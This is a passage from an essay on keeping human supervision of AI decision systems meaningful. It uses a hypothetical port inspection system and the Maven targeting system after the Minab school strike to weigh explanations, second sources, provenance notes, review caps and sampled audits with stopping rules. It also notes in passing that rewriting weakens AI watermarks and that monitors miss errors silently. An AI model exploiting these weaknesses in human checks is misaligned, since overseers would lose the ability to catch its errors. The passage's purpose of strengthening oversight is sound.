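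The method works only if officers can examine evidence, such as the scan and the documents, before the recommendation appears. An officer who receives only the recommendation has no basis for an independent view. Some systems make independent judgment even harder. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), the Maven targeting system drafts a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer who reads the draft first starts from the machine's argument. Deciding before she reads it would do little to protect her from a mistake in the machine's description of the building if she also relies on that description.

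Deciding first also takes time. If the officer needs two minutes to form her own view of each container, 200 containers take nearly seven hours, so the port would probably have to reserve the method for the most serious seizures.

### Making a check cheaper

Experiments with explanations have given mixed results. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that such failures occur because people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it, so an explanation helps only if it makes checking easier than doing the task from scratch.

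In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made people rely less on the AI's wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to use. When the explanation was hard to follow, this benefit shrank or disappeared. People also relied less on wrong answers when they were paid more for correct ones.

This fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a principal investigates less when investigating takes more effort. It also suggests that some apparent laziness is a reasonable response to a badly designed check. An employer can change how much effort a check takes more easily than an employee's character.

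A maze suits explanations unusually well, though, because anyone can follow a route the AI draws and see whether it crosses a wall. The officer cannot check the explanation "undeclared chemicals, because the documents list furniture" in this way, since it does not show her that the documents belong to another firm. *In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help mainly when they let people verify the answer. A button that opened the port's register at the right container would give the officer a quick check. It would cut her search from five minutes to a few seconds and take her to evidence the system had not selected.

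### A second source

Supervisors gain epistemic access, the condition that the officer lacked, when they can check the source data directly or consult a second sensor. The best evidence that this works comes from Allegheny County, where call workers who could hear the caller and open the family's records often corrected for faulty scores. But this was not a randomized trial. A direct trial would plant the same errors for two groups of supervisors, give only one group a separate source, and compare how often each group caught the errors.

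A program can do part of the checking, which helps answer the usual objection that nobody has time to consult a second source for every case. Suppose the port's computer compares the shipper's name in the register with the name on the documents and finds a difference in six of the 200 recommendations in a shift. At five minutes each, the officer can investigate those six in half an hour. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks of this kind for properties that can be checked without judgment.

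Comparing two sources catches only errors that make them disagree. If the port copied its register from the documents, any mistake it copied will appear in both. Two cameras in the same fog have the same weakness. The port therefore needs to know where the second source got its information, as well as what it contains.

### The changes to Maven

The American military has reportedly made changes of this kind since its missiles hit the school in Minab. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, describes dozens of changes to Maven by US Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir. Besides flagging inconsistencies, the software can now help analysts determine whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has also strengthened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before commanders authorise a strike.

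The most promising change is probably that staff now use more open-source intelligence, meaning information anyone can obtain. Military Times, citing a Reuters investigation, reports that the school had its own website and was active on social media. Neither depended on the outdated military database, so an analyst who searched for the location could have found the school without knowing that the database was wrong.

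Maven still cannot correct outdated entries in the military's main databases, according to The Yeshiva World. If an analyst finds a school on a target list and removes it, but the database entry stays the same, the next planner may start with the same mistake. Something similar happened after an analyst noticed the changes at Minab in 2019.

The new functions may also make people more likely to take the lack of a warning as a sign that information is current. Before the strike, some Central Command staff assumed that Maven would warn them about outdated information. Now that it sometimes does, the assumption is more reasonable but could still be dangerous, because outsiders haven't seen how often the software misses something. The Pentagon could test the functions by putting outdated entries into a copy of the database and counting how many the software flags, but no such test is public.

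### Provenance that survives rewriting

A record of a claim's sources would help a supervisor find the evidence behind it, but the record usually gets lost when somebody rewrites the text. Intelligence Community Directive 206 addresses this by requiring analysts at American intelligence agencies to cite their sources in the reports they distribute. The rule still depends on the analyst, who can cite a ship's manifest correctly and be wrong about the cargo because a chatbot misinterpreted the manifest.

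Some language models leave a watermark, a statistical pattern in their choice of words that a detector can recognise. Thorough rewriting or translation weakens it. Even an intact watermark would show only that a machine had written the text, which would give readers a reason to be careful but wouldn't help them find the evidence.

A more useful arrangement would keep the evidence outside the text that people and programs rewrite. In the gas detector example, the director received the sentence "The detector finds leaks reliably." A note beside it that no rewriter could change could preserve the engineer's words, including "18 of the 20 leaks we staged, all of them ammonia". The director could then see in a few seconds that nobody had tested other gases.

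The locked note is only a proposal. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) recommends "auditable decision logs", transparent outputs and compulsory human checkpoints for military AI, but describes no trial of any of them. The nearest evidence comes from Belem and colleagues, whose instructions to preserve a finding's certainty worked only partly. A locked note does not depend on the rewriter following instructions, but a supervisor with 200 recommendations to review may never open it.

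### Fewer cases for each reviewer

Limiting the number of cases gives a reviewer more time for each one. American rules for cervical cancer screening prohibit anyone from examining more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and a laboratory must set a lower limit for people whose performance calls for it. The rules also require a second examination of at least a tenth of the cases that the first examiner judged normal. This can reveal what the first examiner missed, which an override log can't do because it records only what reviewers noticed.

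The right limit depends on how long a proper check takes. If the officer needs five minutes to compare a container with the register, she can check at most 96 containers in an eight-hour shift without a break. A commander who wants 1,000 targets by tomorrow has to find enough reviewers, start earlier or accept that some targets will go unchecked.

Defense One (2026) argues that this limit broke down before the Minab strike, because Maven moved targets along faster than people could validate them. A program that prepares targets faster doesn't speed up human review unless it also makes the targets easier to check.

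A cap gives supervisors time but no evidence, and the *Columbia* managers had two weeks, which did not help them. A cap also costs money, and a manager under pressure can defeat it by shortening the check. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and for review times that don't rise when the work gets more complicated. They also recommend breaks, rotating people between tasks and ending targets that reward volume. These ideas draw on research in other fields, and they did not test them on people who supervise AI agents.

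### When to stop approving each case

The main objection to all these remedies is that they are meant to save an arrangement that no longer makes sense. If a machine is better than its reviewers, their corrections may do more harm than good, as Vaccaro and colleagues' averages suggest. On this view, an organisation should let the machine act and have people forbid certain actions altogether, such as seizing medical supplies, thoroughly check a sample of decisions after the machine has made them, and set a rule for halting the machine when the sample contains too many errors.

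Suppose the port has repaired its system, which now errs in 50 of 5,000 recommendations, or 1 per cent. An officer who spends 30 seconds on each recommendation needs about 42 hours, and if she catches 40 per cent of the errors, she stops 20. In the same 42 hours she could check 500 randomly chosen recommendations against the register, at five minutes each, but she would find only about five errors.

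In return, the port would learn that the system's error rate is probably between 0.4 and 2.3 per cent, and could look for a common cause. If most of the errors involve firms with similar names, one repair to the matching program could prevent more wrongful seizures than the officer would catch in a year. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, as opposed to real-time oversight of single outputs, and treat the two as layers that can work together.

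The port could also add a rule to halt the system once a month's sample of 500 contains 11 errors. With an error rate of 1 per cent, this would happen by chance in about one month out of 75. If the rate rose to 4 per cent, the rule would almost always halt the system, but typically only after about 14 of the month's 25 shifts. By then the system would have made about 110 errors, and the officer would have found 11 of them.

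This may be acceptable for containers, since the port can return the goods and pay compensation, but it is unacceptable for bombs. Sampling is also poor at ruling out rare disasters. If officials check 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and find no disastrous error, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. At that rate, a list of 1,000 targets would contain one such error on average.

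Limits apply to every case, whether or not anyone is paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues favour them because they save people's attention for decisions that need judgment. But limits also rely on correct information. A ban on attacking schools does not protect a school that the database lists as a military facility.

A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows one sensible way to divide the work between radiologists and a program. Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 80,000 women to two groups. In the first, two radiologists read each woman's scans, as is usual in Europe. In the second, a program sent the highest-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one, and the radiologists could see what it had marked as suspicious. Radiologists in the second group found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the first, and did 44 per cent fewer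 readings. The result supports giving difficult cases more attention than easy ones, but not removing people, because at least one radiologist still looked at every woman's scans.

The case for dropping individual approval is strongest when the machine has done better than the reviewer in tests against independent evidence, and the reviewer has no information that the machine lacks. Errors should also be common enough to show up in a sample and mild enough to correct afterwards. Payment codes for cheap medical tests may meet these conditions. If so, Cigna's doctors would do more good by examining 50 denials a day properly than by signing them in batches. Patients could still appeal against the denials that no doctor had examined.

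The evidence favours keeping human checks when an error is irreversible or the reviewer has her own source of information. Allegheny's call workers heard things on the telephone that the tool never received, so removing them would have lost that information. A faster machine is also not necessarily a better one. In Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by the Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. The software has probably improved since then, but a military that wants to drop human checks should publish newer figures first. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), an investigation of early military AI in Somalia, found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm.

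Annett and Giordano propose adjusting a system's autonomy to the mission, with more human involvement when the risk is high and less when time is short. The two rules conflict when a decision is both dangerous and urgent, as it was on the *Vincennes*. A commander can settle some of these conflicts in advance, for example by having people verify every fixed target before a war and forbidding attacks on anything unverified. When a missile may be seconds away, the choice is between trusting the machine and trusting a person who has no time to check. Which is better depends on how each performed in realistic tests.

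Stopping rules also need a condition for restarting and someone who will obey them. Otherwise a halt may achieve as little as OpenAI's two-day pause before the attack on Hugging Face.
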